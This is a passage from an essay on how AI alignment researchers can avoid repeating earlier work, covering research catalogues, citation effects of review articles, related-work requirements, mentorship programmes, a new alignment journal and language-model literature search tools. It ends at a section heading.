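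Errors are a particular problem in a catalogue because readers use it to decide what to open. Someone from AE Studio commented on Arb Research's catalogue that the organisation's entry linked to the right three works but gave them invented titles. The entry also listed a critique that did not seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link. The commenter suspected that a language model had produced the errors. In reply to a separate question, the compilers said they had written the review themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. A wrong title makes a real work harder to find, and a non-existent critique could persuade readers that others have already examined an approach and found it flawed.

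Comments give some idea of who benefits. One reader thanked the compilers for helping them understand the layout of the field a little better each year. Another shared a list of ways to get involved in AI safety without being admitted to a programme. The catalogue's stated aims include helping new researchers find their way and helping people look up something they vaguely remember. Newcomers benefit from learning the main research areas, but they may not yet have a project to compare with earlier work. Comments also come from people who liked or disliked a post enough to respond. Links to the catalogue from later research posts would be better evidence, especially if the author explained how an entry had changed the project.

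### What happens to the papers in a review

A survey might lead researchers to the original papers or replace them. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, tested this with citation data on 5.9 million articles from many academic fields, published between 1990 and 2016 in 1,155 journals. They counted only articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to summarise a field, as review articles. They estimated how an article's citations changed after one of these reviews cited it.

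Citations normally rise for a few years after publication and then fall, so simply comparing an article's citations before and after it was reviewed would be misleading. McMahan and McFarland therefore modelled a separate citation curve for each article. They also controlled for the journal's impact, the article's length and references, and how often other papers cited it alongside reviewed work, which was meant to capture how likely a review was to include it. The outcome excluded citations from the reviews themselves. They estimated the model on samples of the data to keep the computation manageable, and the reported results come from about 144,000 articles with at least ten years of citations.

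In the model's average estimate, an article cited by one review then received about 11 per cent fewer citations a year than it would have otherwise, and an article cited by three received about 30 per cent fewer. The effect varied greatly. Among articles that reviews had cited, the median predicted loss was nearly 40 per cent per review, which is larger because it accounts for the characteristics of those articles, while the 11 per cent describes a baseline article. The model predicted that around 30 per cent of the reviewed articles would gain at least slightly, and that about 12 per cent of those would more than double their citations.

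McMahan and McFarland conclude that later authors typically cite a review instead of the individual papers it covers. The remaining attention shifts to a few papers, often ones that connect separate groups of research but were not central before. This could help alignment researchers who want to learn how their topic relates to another field, since they are more likely to find a paper that connects the two. A researcher whose experiment resembles one in a less prominent paper is worse off. Following the references in recent work will probably lead her to the review and the papers it made prominent, and she will learn of the overlap only if the review describes the less prominent paper precisely enough.

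The study is observational, so its controls may not remove every difference between reviewed and unreviewed papers. Experts might, for instance, tend to write reviews just as a line of work is ending, in which case some of the loss would have happened anyway. Citations are also an imperfect measure of reading, since an author short of space may read five original papers and cite only the review. The results are strong evidence that reviews change whom researchers credit, but weaker evidence that researchers stop reading the originals.

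In Thompson and Hanley's Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, the cited papers may have gained citations. One possible reason for the difference is that scientists seldom cite Wikipedia in journal articles, so someone who learns of a result there must cite the original paper. Someone who learns of it from a review in a respected journal can cite the review instead.

Attention would be uneven even without reviews. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that in fields that produce many papers each year, attention stays on works that are already widely cited, and it is hard for new papers to get noticed. McMahan, writing for the London School of Economics blog Impact of Social Sciences, finds it hard to imagine how researchers could make sense of growing knowledge without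 reviews. He also warns that reviews shape a young field according to the reviewers' perspectives and can reinforce existing barriers, such as those based on gender or race. In alignment, a few overviews could shape how newcomers see the field, so an omission could have lasting effects.

The findings apply less directly to catalogues such as Arb Research's, whose entries are mostly titles and links and so give an author little to cite in place of the original. Adding each work's main result and the conditions under which it holds would make overlaps easier to spot, but would also make it easier for readers to stop at the summary. A reader whose project closely matches an entry would still need to open the original before deciding that her question has an answer.

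## Requiring authors to relate their work to earlier work

Explanations and surveys help only the researchers who look for them. A rule requiring every research post to include a related-work section would also affect authors who don't look. Machine-learning conferences have something close to this rule, but the alignment forums don't.

### The case for a rule

An author can't say how her work differs from earlier work until she knows what that work is. Suppose the researcher with the "belief reader" has to complete the sentence "Earlier methods for reading beliefs from a model's activations do X, whereas mine does Y." She would have to search the literature to write the first half, and even a poor search might turn up a paper that uses the word "probe". She could then drop the project or build on the earlier method. If nobody has done quite the same thing, she may still learn from the papers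 that her training data have a well-known flaw.

The comparison also makes a post clearer, which is useful even when it prevents no rediscovery. Without it, readers can't tell whether the author claims to have invented the method or only to have applied it to a newer model. She may not have decided this herself, and writing the comparison would make her decide. If it takes her 10 hours and saves each reader 3 minutes of working out what is new, it will have saved as much time as it took once 200 people have read the post.

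Academics expect a related-work section and use it to see where an unfamiliar paper fits. A specialist in probing who comes across the belief-reader post is more likely to take it seriously and to offer corrections if it discusses research she knows. This argument for a forum rule was stronger in 2022, when alignment was further from mainstream academic research. Many alignment researchers now write for conferences, where a related-work section is expected.

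Some forum authors dislike sharing credit with academics whose work they never used, but a related-work section doesn't have to praise earlier work. It can explain why existing methods fail on the author's problem, which is often the most useful thing to tell a reader who is about to try them. Other authors believe their problems are too unusual for the academic literature to help. They may be right that nobody has published the exact answer, and people who dismiss a piece of alignment research as decades old can easily miss what is different about it. But the researcher with two hundred classifiers had no exact published answer either, and statisticians still had the correction she needed.

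### Sections written without reading

An author can often meet this requirement without reading the papers she cites. She can copy the references from a recent paper on the same subject, read the abstracts and write a sentence about each. The result looks like any other related-work section, but she hasn't searched beyond someone else's list or learned how the methods work. A reviewer would have to open the cited papers to notice.

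A careless section can do more harm than a missing one. If the researcher misreads an abstract and writes that earlier probes detected only grammatical features, her readers have no reason to look for the probe that detected truth. Many software tools can confirm that a cited paper exists, but the Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, reports that robust tools for checking whether the paper supports the sentence citing it are only just emerging.

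Language models have made it much easier to meet this requirement without reading the earlier work. In *Academic Proof of Work in the Age of LLMs* (2026), the LessWrong user LawrenceC argues that many academic formalities partly serve as a filter. Judging research takes a lot of time, so readers look for visible effort, such as the 30 to 40 hours an author might spend running the expected experiments and formatting a paper. Citing the relevant literature is another sign of effort. A language model can now produce the citations in minutes, though it sometimes invents references.

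LawrenceC describes a crackpot paper that got past other reviewers at a machine-learning conference. It combined dense mathematics with a lot of code written to output the desired results. The reviewers knew they didn't fully understand the mathematics but blamed their own lack of knowledge, and they only skimmed the code. LawrenceC took about an hour to decide the results were wrong, and the conference did not accept the paper. If reviewers can miss fabricated results, they will surely miss a related-work section by an author who hasn't read the cited papers.

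LawrenceC sees no better option than relying more on researchers' reputations, and regrets this because visible effort gave unknown researchers a way in. Some commenters were less pessimistic. One pointed out that hard work had never guaranteed good research, and another suggested asking for things that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

Instead of requiring a full related-work section, a forum could ask each author to name the closest prior work, quote the sentence that states its main result, and say which part of their own claim that result doesn't cover. A model could write this too, but a reader could check it against one paper in a few minutes. The author might still choose the wrong paper, but anyone who knows of a closer one can say so in a comment the same day.

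If a model writes an accurate related-work section, readers get the comparison they need, but the author gets much less from it unless she reads it and follows it up. A rule about the finished text can't ensure that she does.

Requiring authors to relate their work to earlier work would work best on people who can read the literature but haven't bothered to. It can't teach anyone to read papers. Many junior researchers already believe that the literature matters, but don't know how to get through a paper quickly or check that they have understood its main idea. There are also far more papers than anyone can read, and every hour of reading takes time away from the researcher's own work. An experienced colleague who goes through two papers with a junior researcher may help more than a compulsory section would, and so might a good literature review.

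The forums could most easily enforce this requirement on newcomers, because established members post without review. Newcomers are the authors most likely to lack the necessary skills. Some might respond by posting their ideas on social media or keeping them in private documents, where later researchers would have even more trouble finding them. A long search is also rarely worthwhile for a short post based on a few days' work. A rule that applied to every post would take up more of many authors' time than it saved, although readers might benefit.

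An optional prompt would avoid some of these drawbacks. ICLR tried one on its reviewers in 2025, in an experiment that the Alignment Journal summarises. An automated system checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for problems such as vague comments, and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers before the papers' authors saw the reviews. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27 per cent revised their reviews, and evaluators who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. A forum could ask an author, before she posts, whether she has searched for a particular related term. However, most of the reviewers who received suggestions left their reviews unchanged, and reconsidering a project is much harder than revising a paragraph.

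### Before or after the project

A related-work section helps its author most if she writes it before doing the work. In the example of the 200-hour project, a 10-hour search at the start saved an expected 14 hours. If the researcher waits until she has worked for 60 hours, only 140 hours remain, so the expected saving falls to 9.8 hours, slightly less than the search takes. If she waits until only 20 hours of writing remain, the expected saving is 1.4 hours, a net loss of 8.6 hours.

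By then she has already rediscovered the result, and writing the section can only reveal this. That still helps other people, because she can present her experiment as a replication and use the existing name for the method, so that a search for "probe" will find her post. An author who has a language model write the section at this stage also loses less than it might seem, because she has already spent most of the hours that reading could have saved her.

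Timing also affects how honestly an author judges the overlap. If she learns before she starts that someone has already answered her question, she loses only an idea. If she learns this after four months of work, she has a strong reason to find some difference between her work and theirs, and two experiments always differ in some way. She may then write a careful paragraph for the reviewer about a difference that doesn't matter.

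Authors usually submit to forums and conferences after finishing a project, so a requirement to relate it to earlier work usually comes too late to save them time. Forums and conferences could ask authors when they first searched the literature, but couldn't easily verify the answer. Mentors and course staff are present when projects begin, so they could require a search earlier.

### What MATS asks for

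MATS, the training programme that ran the distillation course as SERI MATS, had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its summer 2026 round. Fellows traditionally submit a Research Plan midway through the programme and present their work at a symposium at the end. MATS's *Program Overview* for 2024 placed the plan about one month into a ten-week programme and required fellows to set out their threat model (the danger the project addresses), theory of change (how the project would help) and what they intended to produce.

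Neither description mentions a literature review or a related-work section, though individual mentors may still ask for one. A 2026 group working on AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, preferred applicants who had research experience or knew the subject's literature or tools. This preference applied to choosing applicants and didn't require anyone to compare their project with earlier work.

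The Research Plan would be an obvious place for such a comparison. A fellow who works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks spends 480 hours on the programme. On the earlier assumptions, a 10-hour search would save an expected 33.6 hours if done in the first week and 16.8 if done at the halfway point, so it is worth doing at either time but better done early.

One large group of MATS mentors already has a suitable time for fellows to look for earlier work. Researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects to the fellows, who then have about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. A fellow who found closely related earlier work during that week could choose another project.

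Mentors may make a formal search less necessary. A mentor who proposes a project in her own specialism may already know whether anyone has done it, and MATS fellows can expect at least an hour with their mentor each week. But a mentor in interpretability is less likely to know of a useful method from statistics or argumentation theory. Fellows in the large group also usually end up with a paper, so many will eventually have to write a related-work section for a conference, though only after most of the work is done.

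### Stanford's nearest-neighbour assignment

Stanford University's CS197, a course in which computer-science students carry out a research project, requires a related-work section early on. According to Stanford's *Project* guide, teams submit that section in week 3, an introduction in week 4, and a draft paper in week 9. An earlier assignment teaches them how to read papers, so the course doesn't rely on the related-work section to teach that skill.

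The staff first give each team a "nearest neighbor" paper, the publication most similar to its project, and one or two others for context. Students read the nearest neighbor closely. They must be able to explain in their own words how their project extends or differs from it, and why the difference matters. They then choose the five most relevant works that paper cites and skim each for the problem it addresses, the assumption it makes and its main insight.

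From there the students follow reference lists to older papers and use Google Scholar to find newer ones that cite the papers they already have. They also search for terms they have learned from their reading. They can stop when another paper adds little to what they know, which Stanford expects to happen after about fifteen papers. Teams may divide the reading by topic, as long as the members then explain their papers to one another.

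Next, the team writes each paper's title on a sticky note and arranges the notes on a wall with related papers close together. The students regroup the notes until the papers in each cluster share an approach or assumption, then write a paragraph on what the papers in each cluster have established. This makes it harder to submit a list of summaries copied from abstracts, because the students have to decide what the papers have in common.

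The section ends with what the course calls a "bit flip", in which the students identify an assumption behind the earlier work and explain how their project reverses it. In the guide's made-up example, earlier researchers prevented software errors by formally proving that a program behaves correctly, which is often impractical for complex programs. The new project instead runs several independent copies and looks for disagreements between their outputs. For the belief-reader project, the students might write that earlier probes needed statements labelled as true or false, whereas theirs needs no labels. Anyone who knew of an earlier probe that needed no labels could immediately tell them they were wrong.

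The finished section is 600 to 700 words long, with at least fifteen citations. The staff grade its coverage, clarity, the bit flip, and how well it combines the papers into a single account. They also give feedback, and teams lose marks on the final paper if they ignore it. People who know the subject therefore read the section while there is still time to change the project, though a team could still get by with some skimming.

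Much of the assignment's value probably comes from the nearest-neighbour paper, which the staff find for the students. A forum author would have to find it herself. Suppose she starts from another forum post about belief readers, written by someone who also didn't know about probes. The post's references lead to similar posts, each adding less than the last, and after fifteen of them she concludes that she has covered the subject. Following citations works well within a group of papers that cite one another, but it can miss a whole field that uses different terms.

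The bit flip also encourages students to look for one assumption that all the earlier work shares, and the easiest way to find one is to leave out any paper that doesn't share it. Stanford accepts other kinds of argument, including that a solution from another area needs adapting to the students' problem, which gives students a reason to look outside their own field. The guide doesn't compare teams that did the assignment with teams that didn't, so the assignment's effect on repeated work is unknown.

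A mentorship programme could copy the method with little effort. A mentor who knows the closest paper can name it in a minute, and the fellow can do the remaining steps in the first week. For projects that borrow from another field, the mentor could ask someone in that field to name a second paper.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, which Riedel and MacKinlay manage, has its reviewers do part of the work of relating new papers to earlier ones. It began with invited submissions and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too new to have a record of catching or preventing repeated work.

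Its scope is narrower than the forums'. It looks for results that would still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared, such as theorems, impossibility results and precise conceptual arguments. It will normally decline benchmark papers, surveys without deep synthesis, and interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish. The belief-reader experiment would probably not qualify.

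The journal's written rule on earlier publications concerns the authors' own work. Someone who has already published a shorter version at a conference must cite it, tell the editors and explain what the new version adds. The acceptance criteria don't separately require a related-work section. They don't strictly require novelty either, because the journal will also accept insightful work that translates or brings together existing ideas.

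Accepting papers that explain existing results could encourage researchers to search for earlier work. At a venue that accepts only new results, a researcher who finds that economists proved her theorem years ago may be unable to publish her paper, so she has a reason not to search too hard. At the Alignment Journal, she could write a paper that explains the economists' theorem to alignment researchers and shows how it applies to their problem. The paper would still have to meet the journal's other standards, including being the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now.

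The Alignment Journal intends to publish a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs with each accepted paper. One of the paper's reviewers writes it to help people decide whether to read the paper, and it covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. The journal's founders tested the format on papers from ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offering reviewers $100 per abstract.

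One ODYSSEY paper worked out when wide neural networks with random weights have nearly independent outputs. The authors' abstract named the conjecture behind the work but didn't mention existing results about random networks. The reviewer explained that the paper extends those results in a fairly straightforward but useful way. Another paper modelled how general abilities appear as AI models grow. Its reviewer identified the earlier theory it builds on, in which a model either learns a task or doesn't, and described how the paper replaces that assumption. A newcomer could learn from either reviewer abstract how much of the paper was new. The journal chose these examples to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from them how often reviewers provide such a comparison.

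Reviewers have less reason than authors to exaggerate a paper's novelty, but they can only compare the paper with work they know. The journal therefore plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. It will announce papers under review so that researchers can volunteer or nominate someone else, and editors will usually invite no more than one reviewer whom the authors suggest.

The Alignment Journal is also developing a system that uses language models to suggest reviewers. Its founders think that models are well suited to this because they can draw on many researchers' public work and translate concepts between fields. An editor can dismiss a bad suggestion. The system might catch cases that a related-work section misses. If the researcher with two hundred classifiers submitted her home-made correction, a statistician who reviewed it would recognise the problem even if she didn't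 know the right search term for it.

Expert attention of this kind is expensive. Under one payment scheme the Alignment Journal has proposed, a reviewer would earn $600 for delivering a standard review of a 20-page paper a week early, and $1,500 for delivering an excellent review two weeks early and writing the abstract. The journal's founders consider an average of about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since they estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. Forums could hardly pay for reviews like these. Reviewing the roughly two thousand posts on the Alignment Forum by 2021 would have cost about $6 million at $3,000 per post.

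Review at the journal also comes late. Authors must normally post a preprint before they submit, so a reviewer who recognises an old result can spare readers some confusion, but the author has already spent months on the work. The public may not learn of the overlap, because the journal will publish reviewer abstracts only for papers it accepts, and authors who can't agree with the reviewer on the wording can withdraw. If the journal rejects a paper because it repeats an old theorem, the preprint stays online without a warning unless a reviewer posts one, which the tentative rules allow.

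## Finding earlier work with language models

A search with a language model takes minutes, so a researcher can run one on the day she has an idea and again whenever the project changes. She also doesn't need to know the standard term for what she is looking for. If she calls her classifier a "belief reader", she can describe what it does in a sentence, and a system that searches by meaning can return papers about probes. The researcher with two hundred classifiers may not need to search at all. If she asks a language model how to tell which of her successes are due to chance, it will very probably name the standard statistical corrections, because many textbooks cover them.

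No distillation, survey or mentor covers every topic in every field. A language-model search system could in principle connect any two literatures it can access.

### How a search works

Most tools follow roughly the same steps. Suppose a researcher types, "Can a classifier on a model's activations tell whether the model believes a statement?"

The system first rewrites her question as several queries. In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ten versions of each question. Some focused on the method or the task, some were broader or narrower, and some used different terminology. For the belief reader, one version might be "probing for truthfulness", which includes the word she didn't know. Undermind, a commercial tool for specialists, first asks the user what she is looking for.

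The system then looks for papers that match each query. Besides matching keywords, it can turn the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts on similar subjects get similar embeddings even if they share few words, so the system returns the papers whose embeddings are closest to the query's. It often embeds only titles and abstracts, so it can easily miss a result that appears only in an appendix.

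Next, it follows citations, adding the works that the most promising papers cite and the later works that cite them. This can find relevant papers that the earlier steps missed because their wording is unusual. Pan and colleagues collected all the available references of each promising paper and up to 30 papers citing it, then repeated the process from the best of those.

A language model then judges the candidates. Pan and colleagues' judges scored each paper 0 for a mismatch, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. Three experts rescored 450 of these judgements and agreed with 129 of the 150 full matches. They also thought 12 of the 150 partial matches should have been full matches, so a system that kept only papers scored 2 would lose some relevant ones.

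Finally, many tools write a summary with references. Deep-research tools search in many rounds and produce long reports. Systems that work in rounds are called agents, and they can choose the next query based on what they have found. For example, if an early result mentions "probes", an agent can search for that word.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of all relevant works that a search returns. Precision is the share of returned works that are relevant. Suppose 20 relevant papers exist and a search returns 40 papers, of which 12 are relevant. Its recall is 12/20, or 60 per cent, and its precision is 12/40, or 30 per cent. The researcher has to dismiss 28 irrelevant papers and still misses 8 relevant ones. A longer list of 200 results might include 18 of the 20, which would raise recall to 90 per cent but lower precision to 9 per cent.

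To avoid rediscovery, a researcher mainly needs the closest prior work to be on the list. A recall of 60 per cent doesn't give her a 60 per cent chance of that, because the closest paper is probably easier to find than the average relevant paper if it uses her terms, and harder if it comes from another field.

Most subjects have no complete list of relevant papers, so testers compare search results with a reference set. This might be the reference list of a published paper, the studies included in a medical review, or the combined results of several searches, all of which are incomplete in different ways.

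### How much the systems find

Search systems are good at finding one paper that answers a precise question. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested this with 75 biology questions that each had one target paper. Ai2's own Asta Paper Finder returned the target among its first 30 results for 90.7 per cent of the questions. GPT-5, running in a simple loop with standard search tools, did so for 82.7 per cent.

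On 267 harder computer-science queries, the same two systems scored 39.7 and 26.4 out of 100. For most queries, the score combines estimated recall with a measure of how high the relevant papers ranked. Ai2 chose queries that Paper Finder had struggled with, so everyday performance is probably better. The scores are also rough, because to estimate the number of relevant papers, Ai2 took the number that versions of Paper Finder found and multiplied it by between 2 and 10. Paper Finder cost about 6 cents per query and GPT-5 about 43.

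Pan and colleagues measured recall on 1,111 computer-science questions, each with between 5 and 200 relevant papers. The best complete system was PaperScout, which some of the same researchers had built. Its first 100 results contained 31 per cent of the relevant papers, compared with 8 per cent for Google Scholar. On a smaller set of 100 questions that experts had checked, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found 65 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42 per cent, counting all the results they returned. GPT-5.6 Sol examined about 1,100 candidates per question. It tried many short combinations of keywords, averaging three words per query, which a person could also do.

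These figures may overstate how well the systems find work that uses unfamiliar terms. Pan and colleagues built their reference set with query rewriting, embeddings and citations, although experts also searched for papers missing from the smaller set. If all of these methods missed a paper because its wording was so different, systems were not penalized for missing it too.

High recall can also require a lot of reading. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, gave their own system 250 computer-science papers and tested how many of each paper's references it could recover. Recall exceeded 80 per cent only across about 10,000 results per paper. With the best ranking method, precision was 16.8 per cent and recall 9.6 per cent in the first 20 results, compared with 1.9 per cent and 51.9 per cent in the first 1,000. The papers had about 37 references each, so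 someone who looked through 1,000 titles would find about 19 of those references. At ten seconds per title, that would take nearly three hours.

Precision is low partly because it is measured against the authors' own references, and a paper can be relevant even if they didn't cite it. Sahu and colleagues had a separate language model rate the authors' references and an equal number of the system's top results. It rated 51 per cent of the authors' references as at least moderately relevant, against 86 to 88 per cent of the results from the two best ranking methods. The authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as those methods to choose work by themselves or their co-authors. However, the model was given only the title and abstract of each reference, so a paper cited for one technical detail could look irrelevant, and Sahu and colleagues hadn't checked its ratings against human ones.

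Sahu and colleagues' system also had the full text of a finished paper to work from, whereas a researcher planning a project has only a rough idea. The benchmark *INSPIRE* (2026) comes closer to her situation. It gives agents a research problem with the solution removed, sets a cut-off three months before a later paper on that problem, and checks whether they find the earlier works that paper cites. Agents found a single useful paper more easily than a broad set. One paper is enough if it shows that somebody has already done the whole project, but the researcher needs the broader set if her project partly overlaps with several earlier ones or needs a tool from another field.

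Medical reviews are a stricter test because reviewers try to find every eligible publication. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) repeated the searches for four published reviews with Elicit, a commercial AI research assistant. Elicit's average recall was 39.5 per cent and its average precision 41.8 per cent. The original searches had a recall of 94.5 per cent and a precision of 7.6 per cent. Across the four reviews, Elicit selected 191 publications, of which 81 were eligible, while the original reviewers went through 11,904 records to find 195. Elicit also found 11 eligible publications that the reviewers had missed.

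Elicit missed 125 of the publications in the original reviews. It retrieved 34 of these and then rejected them, but it never retrieved the other 91. At least 76 of those 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searches, so a larger database would not have prevented most of the misses. Lau and Golder ran their searches in February and March 2025, and Elicit may have improved since. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* reports that Elicit found 26 of 106 included studies in a similar test on four glaucoma reviews.

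Earlier results were worse. In the three studies of literature searching covered by *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, a systematic review, general-purpose tools had a recall of 4 to 32 per cent, meaning they missed most of what people found. But they already saved time. In one of the studies, designing a search took 5 to 57 minutes with the tools and 644 minutes without them.

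A researcher planning a project doesn't need to find every relevant study, and a quick search that finds 40 per cent of them is much better than none. But if the search returns nothing close to her idea, that is weak evidence that no such work exists.

### How much alignment work they can search

Elicit searches a database of more than 126 million academic papers, so it doesn't cover forum posts. Tools that search the whole web can find these posts if the search engine returns them. A collection made for alignment research can include them deliberately.

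In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) built a collection from 707 alignment papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. They added blogs, books, newsletter summaries, interview transcripts and wiki pages, and collected about 28,000 LessWrong posts for comparison. The whole collection contained about 54 million words. When they grouped the papers and forum posts by their embeddings, they found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. A tool that searches only papers will therefore miss theoretical work in particular.

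Kirchner and colleagues also trained a classifier to find newer alignment papers. Given one alignment paper and one other paper that alignment researchers had cited, it scored the alignment paper higher about 75 per cent of the time. The classifier is useful for keeping a catalogue of the field up to date, but it is trained to reject work from neighbouring fields, including papers that alignment researchers had cited. If the researcher with two hundred classifiers searched a collection filtered this way, the statistics papers she needed would probably be missing.

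The collection became the Alignment Research Dataset, which the team behind AISafety.info hosts. In 2026, a maintainer said that the public copy was out of date, that the code needed work, and that they were the main bottleneck. The code also didn't collect comments, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to avoid rediscovery, because readers who recognise an old idea in a forum post are likely to say so in the comments.

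In 2026, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety had Anthropic's model Claude build a database of AI safety papers published since 2020. Claude first found about 350 papers, partly from existing lists. The creator then collected every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety and recorded a summary, tags, the authors and the year for each. The database had nearly 4,000 entries at release.

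The entries are meant to be short enough for a model working on a specific problem to read them all and choose which papers to read in full. This would avoid some of the losses at the retrieval stage, because the model would consider every paper instead of only those whose embeddings resembled the query. The creator reported using the database to find datasets for another project, which is one of the few accounts of such a tool helping with actual alignment research.

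The citation rule limits what the database can find. Forum posts rarely appear in the citation records of academic papers, and the creator admitted that posts and anything else not on arXiv would be underrepresented. Work from other fields is missing because a statistician who has never heard of AI alignment has no reason to cite three alignment papers. Since a paper can only cite existing work, the rule finds papers that came after the original 350. It could not find a result from the 1990s that one of those 350 had unknowingly repeated, even without the database's starting date of 2020.

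The database also had gaps within alignment. A reader suggested that it might lack work from Distill and from Transformer Circuits, a website for interpretability research. The creator found that it contained nothing from Distill and was missing two Transformer Circuits papers. The creator has since started adding forum posts, building on the Alignment Research Dataset's code.

Following citations misses many relevant papers even in medicine, where people writing reviews search thoroughly. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production*, a simulation study, found that citation searching alone had a median recall of 36 per cent and a median precision of 2.6 per cent. The simulation doesn't match the database's rule exactly, but it suggests that a collection built mainly from citations will omit much of the relevant literature.

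A researcher would therefore do better to use both an alignment collection, to find forum posts and recent papers from her own field, and a general academic search, to find methods from other fields.

### What alignment researchers ask for

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where participants work on research projects, surveyed established and aspiring alignment researchers about which language-model tools would help them most. The team suggested summarising existing research, expanding outlines into forum posts, and generating examples and counterarguments. Of these, only summarising would directly help someone engage with the literature. One reader wanted a model that could summarise new blog posts well enough to save time, but guessed that models then couldn't.

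The requests in 2026 were more specific. The database's creator wanted to search for datasets and techniques, because useful datasets often appear in little-known papers. Readers asked for forum posts, particular authors, and finer tags within broad subjects such as the robustness of models to attack. One suggested restructuring articles to make their claims easier to compare. That would help most with rediscovery, since two projects can share a topic and a technique and still claim different things. A few commenters' requests don't show what most alignment researchers use.

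### Invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. In a study summarised in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), Walters and Wilder found that 55 per cent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 per cent of GPT-4's were fabricated.

Language models still fabricate references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) compared ten models and found fabrication rates from 11 per cent for GPT-5-mini to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer references than most of the others, so its rate may be lower partly because it cited only what it was likely to get right. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that 14 to 95 per cent of their references were invalid, depending on the model, and that letting models search online had no consistent effect.

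Web links are more reliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked links from ten 2025 models and agents with web search. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this measure, the models and agents invented 3 to 13 per cent of their links. Deep-research agents invented 10.7 per cent and models that did a single search invented 4.8 per cent, but the difference came from Google's agent, which invented 13.3 per cent of its links and supplied nearly three-quarters of all the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5 per cent.

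Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking links before they answered. The share of broken links fell from 16 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, and to below 1 per cent for the other two models. The tool couldn't classify another 10 to 20 per cent of links, often because a website blocked automated visits, though most of those links worked in a real browser. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had marked as broken.

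A researcher checking whether her idea is new usually loses only a few minutes to an invented reference, because she notices when she tries to open the paper. But if she doesn't try to open it, she might abandon a good project because a paper that doesn't exist seems to have answered her question.

### Misleading summaries

A misleading summary of a real paper is harder to notice than an invented reference. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues compared the information that Elicit and a human reviewer took from medical trials. Elicit's version was equivalent to the reviewer's in 21 per cent of cases and contained more information in 29 per cent. In the other half, it matched only partly or differed. A partial match may be correct but lack an important detail. Suppose a paper found that a probe for truth worked only on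 short factual statements. If the summary leaves out that limit, a researcher who works on long arguments may think her question has already been answered.

Long reports have the same problem on a larger scale. Bragg and colleagues graded answers to 100 computer-science questions on relevance, coverage of the subject, and whether the citations supported the claims. Elicit scored 85.5 out of 100 and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 79.4, which was no better than GPT-5 in a simple loop. But experts who ranked some of the answers consistently placed Elicit's lower than expected from its score, and Bragg and colleagues didn't check whether quoted passages appeared in the cited papers. These reports, like catalogue entries, are a reasonable way to decide which papers to open.

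### Results that follow the searcher's words

Searching by meaning reduces a researcher's dependence on her own vocabulary but doesn't eliminate it. If she describes her problem in alignment terms, the closest embeddings will tend to belong to other alignment papers. Following their citations then leads to more alignment papers, and Pan and colleagues warn that further searching can reinforce a wrong direction. Models also favour highly cited papers when they write references, according to research summarised in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, so an obscure paper from another field is even less likely to turn up.

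Agents have particular difficulty with exclusions. One of Pan and colleagues' example questions was for work on remote replication but not local replication. Three agents treated the excluded term as something to look for, and none found any of the eight relevant papers. GPT-5.6 Sol found 82 per cent of the relevant papers for questions about a particular task or dataset, but only 41 per cent for questions with limits on what to include.

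This is a problem for research because authors often describe what is new about their work by what it leaves out. If the belief-reader project is new because it needs no labelled statements, the researcher will want to search for "probes that work without labels". A system that ignores "without" will return many papers on ordinary probes, and she may conclude that nobody has done it her way. She could instead search for "unsupervised", the usual term for methods without labels, and check each result herself.

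These benchmarks don't show how often a system finds the same idea under another field's name. Bragg and colleagues included queries with uncommon or incorrect jargon, but reported a single score for these and other difficult queries. The main argument for searching by meaning is therefore plausible but largely untested.

A researcher can ask a model what other fields call her problem, then search for those terms too. If she is testing two hundred classifiers, for example, she could ask about "many tests, some of which succeed by chance".

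## Checking with language models whether an idea is new

A novelty check is a judgement of whether an idea already exists in earlier work. Someone must find the right paper and recognise the idea in it, even if the paper uses the word "probe" for what the researcher calls a "belief reader". Conversely, two papers on "truth probes" may be about different questions.

The check has four steps. The researcher states her claim, finds papers that might contain it, compares their claims with hers despite differences in terms or notation, and decides how much of hers is new. A language model can attempt all four, and a mistake at any step can make an old idea look new.

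### How each step fails

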